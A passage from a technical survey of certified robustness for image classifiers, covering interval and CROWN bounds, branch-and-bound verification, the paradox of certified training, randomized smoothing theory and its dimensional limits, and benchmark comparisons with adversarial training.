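and change two quantities as training proceeds. The radius ε starts at zero, where the bounded loss equals the clean loss, and rises slowly to its target. Meanwhile, κ falls from 1 to either ½ or 0, whichever works better. The slow rise in ε was essential. In their tests on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, no network trained without it at a radius of 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy, about what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer.

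Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, worked out why the start is so difficult. When a layer has n inputs and random weights centred on zero, the affine step multiplies the average width of the ranges by n times the average absolute weight. The ReLU then halves it, on average. Each layer therefore widens the ranges by a factor of

(n/2) · average |W|.

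With standard initial weights, this factor is √n/4 for a layer with n inputs, which is 45.25 for the layer with 32,768 inputs in their network. They instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the average absolute weight 2/n and the factor exactly 1.

Shi and colleagues also found that IBP training switches off too many neurons. If the whole input range of a ReLU lies below zero, its output is always zero and adds no width to later ranges. Training therefore favours such neurons, but they don't help tell classes apart. Batch normalisation recentres and rescales the inputs to a layer's neurons, and adding it to every layer reduces the imbalance between active and inactive neurons. Shi and colleagues also added two penalties while ε grows. One penalises ranges inside the network for becoming much wider than those at the input, and the other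 penalises active neurons for contributing much more or much less to a layer's output than inactive ones.

With these changes, 160 passes through CIFAR-10 gave better certified accuracy than earlier recipes had reached with 2,000 or more. Much of the gain came from batch normalisation, which raised average certified accuracy from 30.57% to 32.99% in repeated runs at 8/255. Adding the new initialisation and the penalties together raised it to 34.42%. Adding the initialisation without the penalties slightly lowered the average, to 32.37%, so it seems to help mainly in combination with them.

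### Linear relaxations

CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), gives tighter bounds by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs. It bounds each neuron's output above and below by linear functions of the previous layer. It then substitutes these functions backwards, layer by layer, until the bound on the margin is a linear function of the input, whose minimum over the ball is easy to find. The substitution adds up each input's coefficients, so the effects of one input through different neurons can cancel.

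The difficult case is an unstable ReLU, whose input z can be either negative or positive. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the straight line

u(z − l)/(u − l)

lies on or above the ReLU throughout the range. For the lower line, CROWN uses z if u is larger than |l|, and 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the two lines small.

In the example network, both ReLUs have inputs between −2ε and 2ε, so the upper line is z/2 + ε. Adding the two lines gives

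(x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε = x₁ + 2ε,

where x₂ has cancelled. This is at most 3ε, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 3ε. Robustness is now provable for radii up to about 0.83, compared with 0.625 for intervals. At ε = 1 the bound is −0.5, which is better than −1.5 but still proves nothing.

CROWN needs a range for every ReLU's input and runs a separate backward substitution to find each layer's ranges, so its computation grows with the square of the network's depth. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* proposes CROWN-IBP, which finds the inner ranges with intervals and uses CROWN only for the final bound. The computation then grows in proportion to depth. Training usually starts with this tighter bound and gradually replaces it with the pure interval bound as ε rises.

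### Splitting the problem after training

After training, a defender can use a slower, more precise verifier such as branch and bound. It first computes a quick bound. If that bound doesn't prove robustness, it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and computes a new bound for each. Fixing a ReLU removes the error from its relaxation, because the ReLU then outputs its input z when on and 0 when off.

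For the example network at ε = 1, CROWN's first bound is −0.5, so the verifier splits on the first ReLU:

- **First ReLU off.** It contributes 0 and the second contributes at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. This case is proved.
- **First ReLU on.** It contributes x₁ + x₂, and the second contributes at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. The total can be as high as 3, so the bound is still −0.5 and the verifier splits again.
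  - **Second ReLU on.** The total is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. The margin is at least 0.5.
  - **Second ReLU off.** The total is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2. The margin is again at least 0.5.

Every case now has a positive bound, so the input is robust at ε = 1. Splitting alone would not have let the interval method prove this, because with both ReLUs on, each would still have an upper bound of 2 and the bound for that case would be −1.5.

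Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU in a case as active or inactive, linear programming can decide that case, so with enough time the method always reaches the right answer. But each split can double the number of cases, so the method works best on networks whose training has left few ReLUs undecided.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

CROWN is often worse than intervals for training, even though it usually certifies many more inputs on an ordinary network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five methods, at a test radius of 0.3. They measured tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius on a separate, ordinarily trained network.

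| Bound used for training | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

(hBox treats affine layers exactly but uses intervals for unstable ReLUs. DeepZ has the same upper line as CROWN and a parallel lower line. The CROWN-IBP network here used that bound to the end of training, whereas the usual recipe, which finishes with intervals, can often beat pure IBP.)

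hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so it certifies every input that IBP does. The best network for hBox must therefore have at least as high a certified accuracy as the best for IBP, so the looseness of intervals cannot itself be an advantage. Training with hBox gave a worse result, so gradient descent must have failed to find the better networks. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss, which are shown in the table's middle columns.

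The first, continuity, concerns jumps in the bound as the weights change. Take a network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN's lower line is 0 and its lower bound on the output is 1. As soon as w is positive, CROWN switches to the other line and the bound becomes w, which drops it from 1 to almost 0. Just to the right of the jump, following the gradient increases w, even though a tiny decrease would raise the bound far more. Intervals give a bound of 1, the true minimum, on both sides of the jump, so CROWN is usually but not always tighter than intervals.

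Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If training shifts the first-layer weights along a straight line, the interval bound changes as a piecewise linear function. CROWN and DeepZ use the slope u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on the weights. Each further layer combines many such ratios, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, Jovanović and colleagues' formula allows a degree of up to 60,000. Such functions can have many poor local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

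This account fits the table, but the five methods differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. A more controlled experiment added artificial looseness to intervals and varied the number of jumps while keeping tightness roughly comparable. At one setting, certified accuracy fell from 78.3% with the fewest jumps to 11.3% with the most. But the formula that adds more jumps also makes the loss steeper between them, so the jumps may not explain the whole drop. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter methods, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

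### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested the explanation by smoothing the loss surface while keeping the tight bound. They replaced the loss at weights θ with its average over random Gaussian shifts of θ. Under mild conditions this average has no jumps, and it makes local optima shallower. In the one-weight example, the jump at w = 0 becomes a slope that gradient descent can follow.

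The average can't be computed exactly, so its gradient has to be estimated. One method, PGPE, shifts the weights by a random amount in opposite directions, compares the two losses, and moves the weights towards the lower loss. It repeats this for many random shifts and needs no derivatives. The table compares certified accuracy with and without this smoothing for a small three-layer network. The bound called CROWN here is DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN.

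| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, CROWN beats IBP in every row, as the explanation predicts. But the reversal is partly due to IBP getting worse, probably because PGPE's gradient estimates are crude. Smoothed CROWN beats ordinary IBP training only at the two smaller radii.

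A faster method, RGS, averages the gradients at a few shifted copies of the weights and works on larger networks. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%. Ordinary IBP training reached 45.36% on the same network, so CROWN's tighter bound was well ahead even without smoothing. The paradox therefore depends on the network and the radius. RGS gives weaker evidence about jumps than PGPE does, because averaging the gradients on either side of a jump does not measure the jump's size.

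Smoothing has not replaced IBP. Balauca and colleagues did not have the resources to use CROWN to train the seven-layer network that produced the best published results, and they note that the paradox may have other causes that remain. Kaulen and colleagues reported in 2026 that the leading certified training methods still use IBP, now usually together with adversarial attacks.

### What intervals can and cannot prove

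Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Baader and colleagues that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. With a perfect training method, certified accuracy could therefore be far higher than it is in practice.

However, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for a certain dataset of three points on a line, whichever feed-forward ReLU network the defender builds, intervals will fail to prove some robustness requirement that a classifier could meet. This is compatible with Baader and colleagues' theorem because that theorem allows a small error and a different network for each level of precision.

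A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose that the points −2 and 2 belong to a negative class and 0 to a positive one, and that the classifier's score is

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|.

The score has the correct sign whenever the attacker moves a point by less than 1. Interval bounds can prove this for the two outer points. But around 0, they include the case where both ReLUs equal ε, which is impossible because x cannot be positive and negative at once. The resulting bound, 1 − 2ε, proves robustness only for radii below 0.5. A better-designed network can raise this limit.

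## How does randomized smoothing prove robustness?

Randomized smoothing proves robustness using only the network's outputs. It adds different random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote shares by much. If the winning class is far enough ahead, no change within a certain ℓ2 radius can make another class win.

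Smoothing only needs the network's predictions, so it works with networks of any size, while interval bounds have to be computed through every layer. Lécuyer and colleagues used smoothing, under the name PixelDP, to build the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but their guarantee was loose. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise, and most later work builds on that result.

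### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Call the network that classifies the noisy copies the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + η) = c is most probable,

where η adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues' theorem states that g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

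R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

measured in Euclidean distance. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB. Defenders usually bound pB by 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of at least 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

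The theorem holds for any network f, even a very fragile one. The guarantee applies to g, the vote over f's predictions on noisy inputs, so the defender has to deploy g rather than f alone.

### Why the guarantee holds

In a case with two classes, A and B, the defender knows that f assigns class A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above ½. The attacker moves the input by δ, and the defender wants to know whether f still assigns A to most noisy copies of x + δ.

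1. **Look for the worst base classifier.** Many different classifiers give A the share p at x. If A keeps its majority at x + δ even for the one that does worst there, it keeps it for all of them.
2. **Decide where that classifier answers A.** It has to answer A on a region that contains a share p of the noise around x but as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, gives the solution: fill the region with the points where the second noise density is smallest relative to the first.
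3. **Find the shape of the region.** For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst classifier therefore answers A up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and B beyond it.
4. **Locate the boundary.** Along any one direction the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. For A to have the share p, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x.
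5. **Move the input.** The boundary is now closer by the length of δ, so A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With more classes, the same reasoning shows that the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The leading class stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ, and solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives the general formula.

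The base classifier could be the one in step 3, so the vote shares alone cannot prove a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares changes the smoothed prediction. The set of perturbations that Gaussian smoothing can certify from the vote shares is therefore exactly an ℓ2 ball.

For the two-ReLU network from the earlier sections, the nearest mistake to the input (0, 0) is at (1.25, 0). With σ = 0.5, the network classifies about 99.36% of the noisy copies correctly, so its smoothed version has a certified radius of about 1.245. This radius is close to the distance of 1.25 because nearly all the misclassified copies lie beyond one straight line, as in the worst case of the proof.

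The corners of a two-dimensional ℓ∞ ball are √2 times its radius from the center, so this certificate also covers an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.88. For the unsmoothed network, interval bounds certified a radius of 0.625 and CROWN about 0.83. Smoothing does well here partly because, in two dimensions, converting to ℓ∞ only divides the radius by √2.

### Counting votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues' procedure for certifying an input is:

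1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on the class's true share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh sample matters because the votes used to pick the winner are likely to overstate its share. Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the true share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with a probability of only 0.1%. If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the bound is about 0.989, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.02 smaller than it would be for a known share of 0.99.

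For each input, a smoothing certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because the sampled noise was unrepresentative, whereas interval bounds are certain apart from rounding errors.

The confidence requirement also limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the defender can only conclude that the true share is at least 0.001^(1/n):

| Unanimous votes | Proven vote share | Largest radius |
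|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

At the bottom of the table, ten times as many votes increase the largest certifiable radius by only about half a σ. Even if a classifier gives the same answer everywhere, so that its true radius is infinite, a defender with 100,000 votes can certify at most 3.81σ. A defender therefore needs a larger σ to certify large radii.

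A defender who only wants a prediction can use far fewer votes and abstain when the top two classes are too close. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, this procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 votes and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can exploit abstention by finding a point just inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied. The ideal smoothed classifier still gives the right answer there, but the sampled version will often abstain.

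A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an input the attacker has already altered can still be certified, and that a classifier which always gives the same answer certifies every input. If the certified radius at the received input exceeds the attacker's radius ε, a defender who knows ε can conclude only that the attack didn't change the prediction the original input would have had.

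### Training the base classifier on noise

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of σ√3,072 ≈ 27.7, while the largest provable radius is about 1.9. A network trained only on clean images makes many mistakes on images this noisy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without noise in training.

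Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with the same Gaussian noise used for smoothing. On ImageNet, a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with PixelDP's 16% at that radius. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 44%, but certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3.0. Training the base classifier on adversarial examples can raise certified accuracy further.

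### Matching the noise to the perturbation set

The defender chooses the smoothing noise based on the mathematical form of the perturbation set. Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 ball because both are rotationally symmetric. Other perturbation sets need different noise distributions.

The ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. For this set, a good choice is uniform noise, which draws each coordinate's noise evenly from −λ to λ. The noisy copies then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. If the attacker moves the input by v, the cube moves with it, and the part of the old cube that the new one misses is at most

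(|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|) / 2λ

of its volume. The winning class can lose no more than this share of the vote. If it starts with p, it keeps its majority for every ℓ1 change smaller than 2λ(p − ½). The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, developed a general theory of which noise shape to use. Their answer is the Wulff crystal of the perturbation set, a shape from the physics of how crystals minimise surface energy. It is a sphere for the ℓ2 ball, a cube for the ℓ1 ball, and a complicated polytope for the ℓ∞ ball that approaches a sphere, in the relevant sense, as the dimension grows. They prove this choice optimal only for inputs whose correct class barely has a majority, and only among noise distributions that are equally spread out in a certain sense.

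In experiments, the shape of the noise made a large difference for ℓ1. At a radius of 2.0 on CIFAR-10, uniform noise certified 43% of test images, while the earlier method with Laplace noise certified 16%. On ImageNet the figures were 42% and 26%. For ℓ2, none of the spherical alternatives that Yang and colleagues tried beat Gaussian noise.

### Why ℓ∞ is difficult in high dimensions

To cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in d dimensions, a defender can certify an ℓ2 radius of ε√d, which reaches the ball's corners. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this radius is the 1.74 calculated earlier. At σ = 0.5, the vote share must then be about 0.9998. Even 10,000 unanimous votes are too few to prove a share that high. With 100,000 votes, the proof allows at most ten for other classes.

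ImageNet models usually take inputs with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 therefore requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.09. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be at least 1.6, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

Several groups asked in 2020 whether a better noise distribution could avoid this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, symmetric and continuous, with variance σ². If the top two classes have probabilities p₁ ≥ ½ and p₂, the largest ℓ∞ radius that anyone can certify for every base classifier is at most

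σ/(2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. Independent noise typically changes this sum by about σ√d. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε changes it by εd, which exceeds the change from noise once ε passes about σ/√d.

For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, this limit is about 16/255, and Gaussian noise certifies about 5.3/255. A better distribution might triple the radius at that vote share, but the radius would still shrink in proportion to 1/√d. Kumar and colleagues prove that the uniform noise that works so well for ℓ1 has an ℓ∞ radius below 2√3σ/d, or about 0.14/255 in the same example.

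Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution, including ones with dependent coordinates. Suppose that the noise guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier whenever the top two vote shares differ by more than some gap, written here as γ. Then for at least 99% of the coordinates, the average squared noise must be at least some constant times

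ε² · d · (1 − γ)/γ².

For a fixed ε and γ, the variance of the noise on each pixel must therefore grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d is almost the best possible with smoothing.

Yang and colleagues' version also covers noise whose distribution depends on the input. It requires that some classifier can still tell apart any two inputs at distance 1 or more after the noise. Under this condition, for a fixed vote share that is close enough to ½, the certified ℓp radius is at most of order

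min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

This is 1/√d for ℓ∞ and a constant for ℓ1 and ℓ2.

A larger image is not always harder to protect, even under these theorems. Cohen and colleagues observed that higher-resolution images remain recognisable under more noise. Suppose an image is enlarged from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels without gaining detail. A classifier can average each block of 4 × 4 pixels, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of four, so it can tolerate four times the σ. The certified ℓ2 radius and √d both become four times as large, so the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

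This agrees with Blum and colleagues' result, since the variance and the number of pixels have both grown sixteenfold. The noise fails Yang and colleagues' condition because it hides a difference in a single pixel, but recognising objects rarely depends on one pixel. In practice, though, even CIFAR-10's small images need more noise than classifiers handle well.

Dimension also matters less for ℓ2 than some bounds suggest. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a theorem by Wu and colleagues that limits the certified ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing roughly a fraction pA of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is close to σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ in any dimension.

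All these limits apply to certificates that use only the vote shares. A method by Dvijotham and colleagues collects more information about the base classifier and can certify larger radii, but according to Yang and colleagues, it is 100 times slower.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, runs each noisy copy of the input through a denoiser and then an ordinary classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it applies unchanged to the denoiser and classifier together.

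Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove Gaussian noise, and their training covers many noise levels. At step t of its noise schedule, the model expects an image of the form

√α · x + √(1 − α) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where α falls as t rises. Smoothing produces x plus noise of size σ. Multiplying this by √α gives the right form if (1 − α)/α = σ², so the defender picks the step at which this holds. These models scale pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles the noise, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1 and the matching α is ½.

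A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise over many steps. Carlini and colleagues instead use the model to estimate the clean image in one step, which is much faster and also gave higher accuracy. They suggest that further steps can destroy information about the original image but cannot add any.

The denoiser makes mistakes, and they grow with σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write its output as

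x + σ · (true noise − estimated noise).

The classifier therefore receives images that differ systematically from its training data, a problem known as covariate shift. Carlini and colleagues had already reduced it by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead draw random noise, adjust it by gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. This resembles PGD, but it adjusts the random noise rather than an attacker's perturbation, and the certificate still comes from unadjusted random noise.

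The table gives certified accuracy at different ℓ2 radii.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 12.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, unmodified classifier (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on hard noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% | 29% |

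The rows differ in more than the method. Compared with Cohen and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues used much larger classifiers and extra training data. Hedayatnia and colleagues used smaller classifiers than Carlini and colleagues, and tested on only 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images.

Hedayatnia and colleagues hold the classifier fixed in their own comparison. On CIFAR-10, replacing random noise with hard noise in fine-tuning raised certified accuracy from 57.0% to 62.8% at a radius of 0.5 and from 42.8% to 46.6% at 1.0. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 68% to 74% at 0.5 and from 22% to 29% at 3.0. Each ImageNet figure is based on 100 images and has a standard error of about four points, so the CIFAR-10 gains are better evidence.

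Even the best ImageNet result gives little protection against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 in 150,528 dimensions guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about a third of one brightness step.

### Choosing the noise for each input

A larger σ makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers accuracy. The best σ differs from one image to another, but letting it depend on the input is risky because the theorem assumes the same noise at x and x + δ, and an attacker could change σ by altering the input.

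*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that σ only has to stay constant near the input. If σ doesn't change within a radius Rσ, and ordinary smoothing with that σ certifies a radius Rc, the prediction is constant within the smaller of the two radii. The 2024 method of the same name is unrelated.

The method obtains Rσ by treating the choice of σ as a classification problem and smoothing that classifier too. The first smoothed classifier, which has its own fixed noise level, selects one of a few values of σ by vote, and the vote certifies that choice. A second smoothed classifier labels the image using the chosen σ. Each stage is allowed half of the total error probability, which keeps the overall confidence at 99.9%.

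They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 votes and three noise levels. All rows use diffusion denoising, and Multiscale is an earlier method with input-dependent noise:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% | 2.15% |
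| Dual, same classifier | 68.34% | 41.28% | 29.01% | 12.73% | 4.73% | 1.83% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.51% | 39.15% | 28.46% | 15.95% | 7.91% | 2.34% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% | 3.14% |

The zeros follow from the limit of 3.20σ for 10,000 votes, which is 0.8 at σ = 0.25 and 1.6 at σ = 0.5.

After fine-tuning, the dual method beats Multiscale at every nonzero radius in the table. Sun and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, or about six percentage points. On ImageNet, the dual method certifies 60.6% at a radius of 0.5 and Multiscale certifies 55.8%, but at 2.0 Multiscale leads, 25.2% to 17.0%.

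With the same classifier, however, the best fixed σ beats the dual method at every radius in the table. Even the fine-tuned version does worse than the best fixed σ up to a radius of 1.25, although the fixed versions had no fine-tuning. Input-dependent noise is useful when one classifier has to work at many radii. A defender who knows the full perturbation set knows the radius in advance and can choose the σ that works best for it.

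### Certificates without thousands of votes

Lin and colleagues (2026) try to replace most of the voting. They run the classifier once on the unaltered image and approximate the network near that image with a linear function. From this approximation, they estimate how the noise would spread the class scores, fit a probability distribution to the result, and draw votes from it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing with up to a tenth of the computation.

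These votes come from a linear approximation of the network. The confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the approximation. The approximation is accurate for small noise, but smoothing noise is large. Lin and colleagues give a theoretical justification for the certificate, but a defender who relies on it has to trust the approximation as well as the sampling.

Two other approaches replace the full vote count with something that takes less computation. *RRISE* (2026) uses a surrogate model to estimate the radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates with marginal guarantees, which hold on average across inputs rather than for each one.

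## Which defence is more accurate on the same task?

On most image benchmarks, adversarial training produces more accurate networks than certified training, both on unaltered images and under attack. Certified training sacrifices some accuracy to provide proofs of robustness. The loss depends on the dataset and the perturbation radius, and is measured most fairly by training the same network with both methods.

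### One network, eight training methods

Mao and colleagues built the CTBENCH benchmark to make such comparisons. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network with two adversarial methods and six certified ones. The adversarial methods were PGD training and EDAC, a newer variant whose robustness carries over better to new images. They tuned every method separately because earlier papers had often compared a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one.

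A verifier then had up to 1,000 seconds per image to find a proof. Empirical robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks and with a similarly strong combination of attacks on the certified ones.

The table shows two adversarial methods, PGD and EDAC, and two certified methods, plain IBP and MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of a PGD loss and an interval loss. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs. Each cell gives clean and empirical robust accuracy in per cent, and cells for the certified methods add certified accuracy as a third figure.

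| Dataset and radius | Ordinary training (clean) | PGD | EDAC | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 / 93.83 | 99.51 / 95.02 | 98.54 / 94.30 / 93.80 | 98.74 / 94.55 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 89.18 / 72.42 | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 / 35.93 | 78.95 / 42.48 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 |
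| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 / 33.16 | 46.79 / 33.16 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points compared with ordinary training, and MTL-IBP lowers it by a further 9.9. At 8/255, the drops are 12.6 points and a further 24.4. Making the network's robustness provable therefore accounts for more of the lost clean accuracy than making it resist attacks.

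Robust accuracy, by contrast, is 4.7 points higher with PGD training than with MTL-IBP at 2/255, but the two are level at 8/255. At the larger radius, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is only half a point below the PGD network's accuracy under attack. A defender who cared only about attacked images could therefore switch from PGD training to MTL-IBP at that radius and gain proofs with almost no loss of accuracy. Switching from EDAC would lose about seven points.

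On MNIST at 0.3, the gap is nearly gone. MTL-IBP certifies 93.90% of images, about one point less than EDAC's accuracy under attack, and its clean accuracy is 0.8 points lower than EDAC's.

Mao and colleagues conclude that certified training can beat PGD training under attack at large radii. The evidence is good on MNIST, where TAPS, a certified method, leads PGD training by 94.66% to 93.83% and repeated runs differ by only about 0.1 points. The evidence is weak on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best certified method leads PGD training by 0.18 points but its certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.62 points across three runs. EDAC beats every certified method in both cases.

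Randomized smoothing does worse than either approach on these ℓ∞ tasks. Mao and colleagues compare their results with a recent adaptive version by Lyu and colleagues, which at its best noise levels certified 51.98% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255. The weaker performance is expected given the √d penalty for converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞.

### What zero certified accuracy means

Mao and colleagues report approximately zero certified accuracy for every adversarially trained network, based on ten time-outs for each. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time.

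Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. The MTL-IBP network at 2/255 is one of the most provably robust in the benchmark, yet interval bounds alone certify only 0.62% of test images for it. CROWN-IBP certifies 23.31% for the same network, and the full verifier certifies 64.41%.

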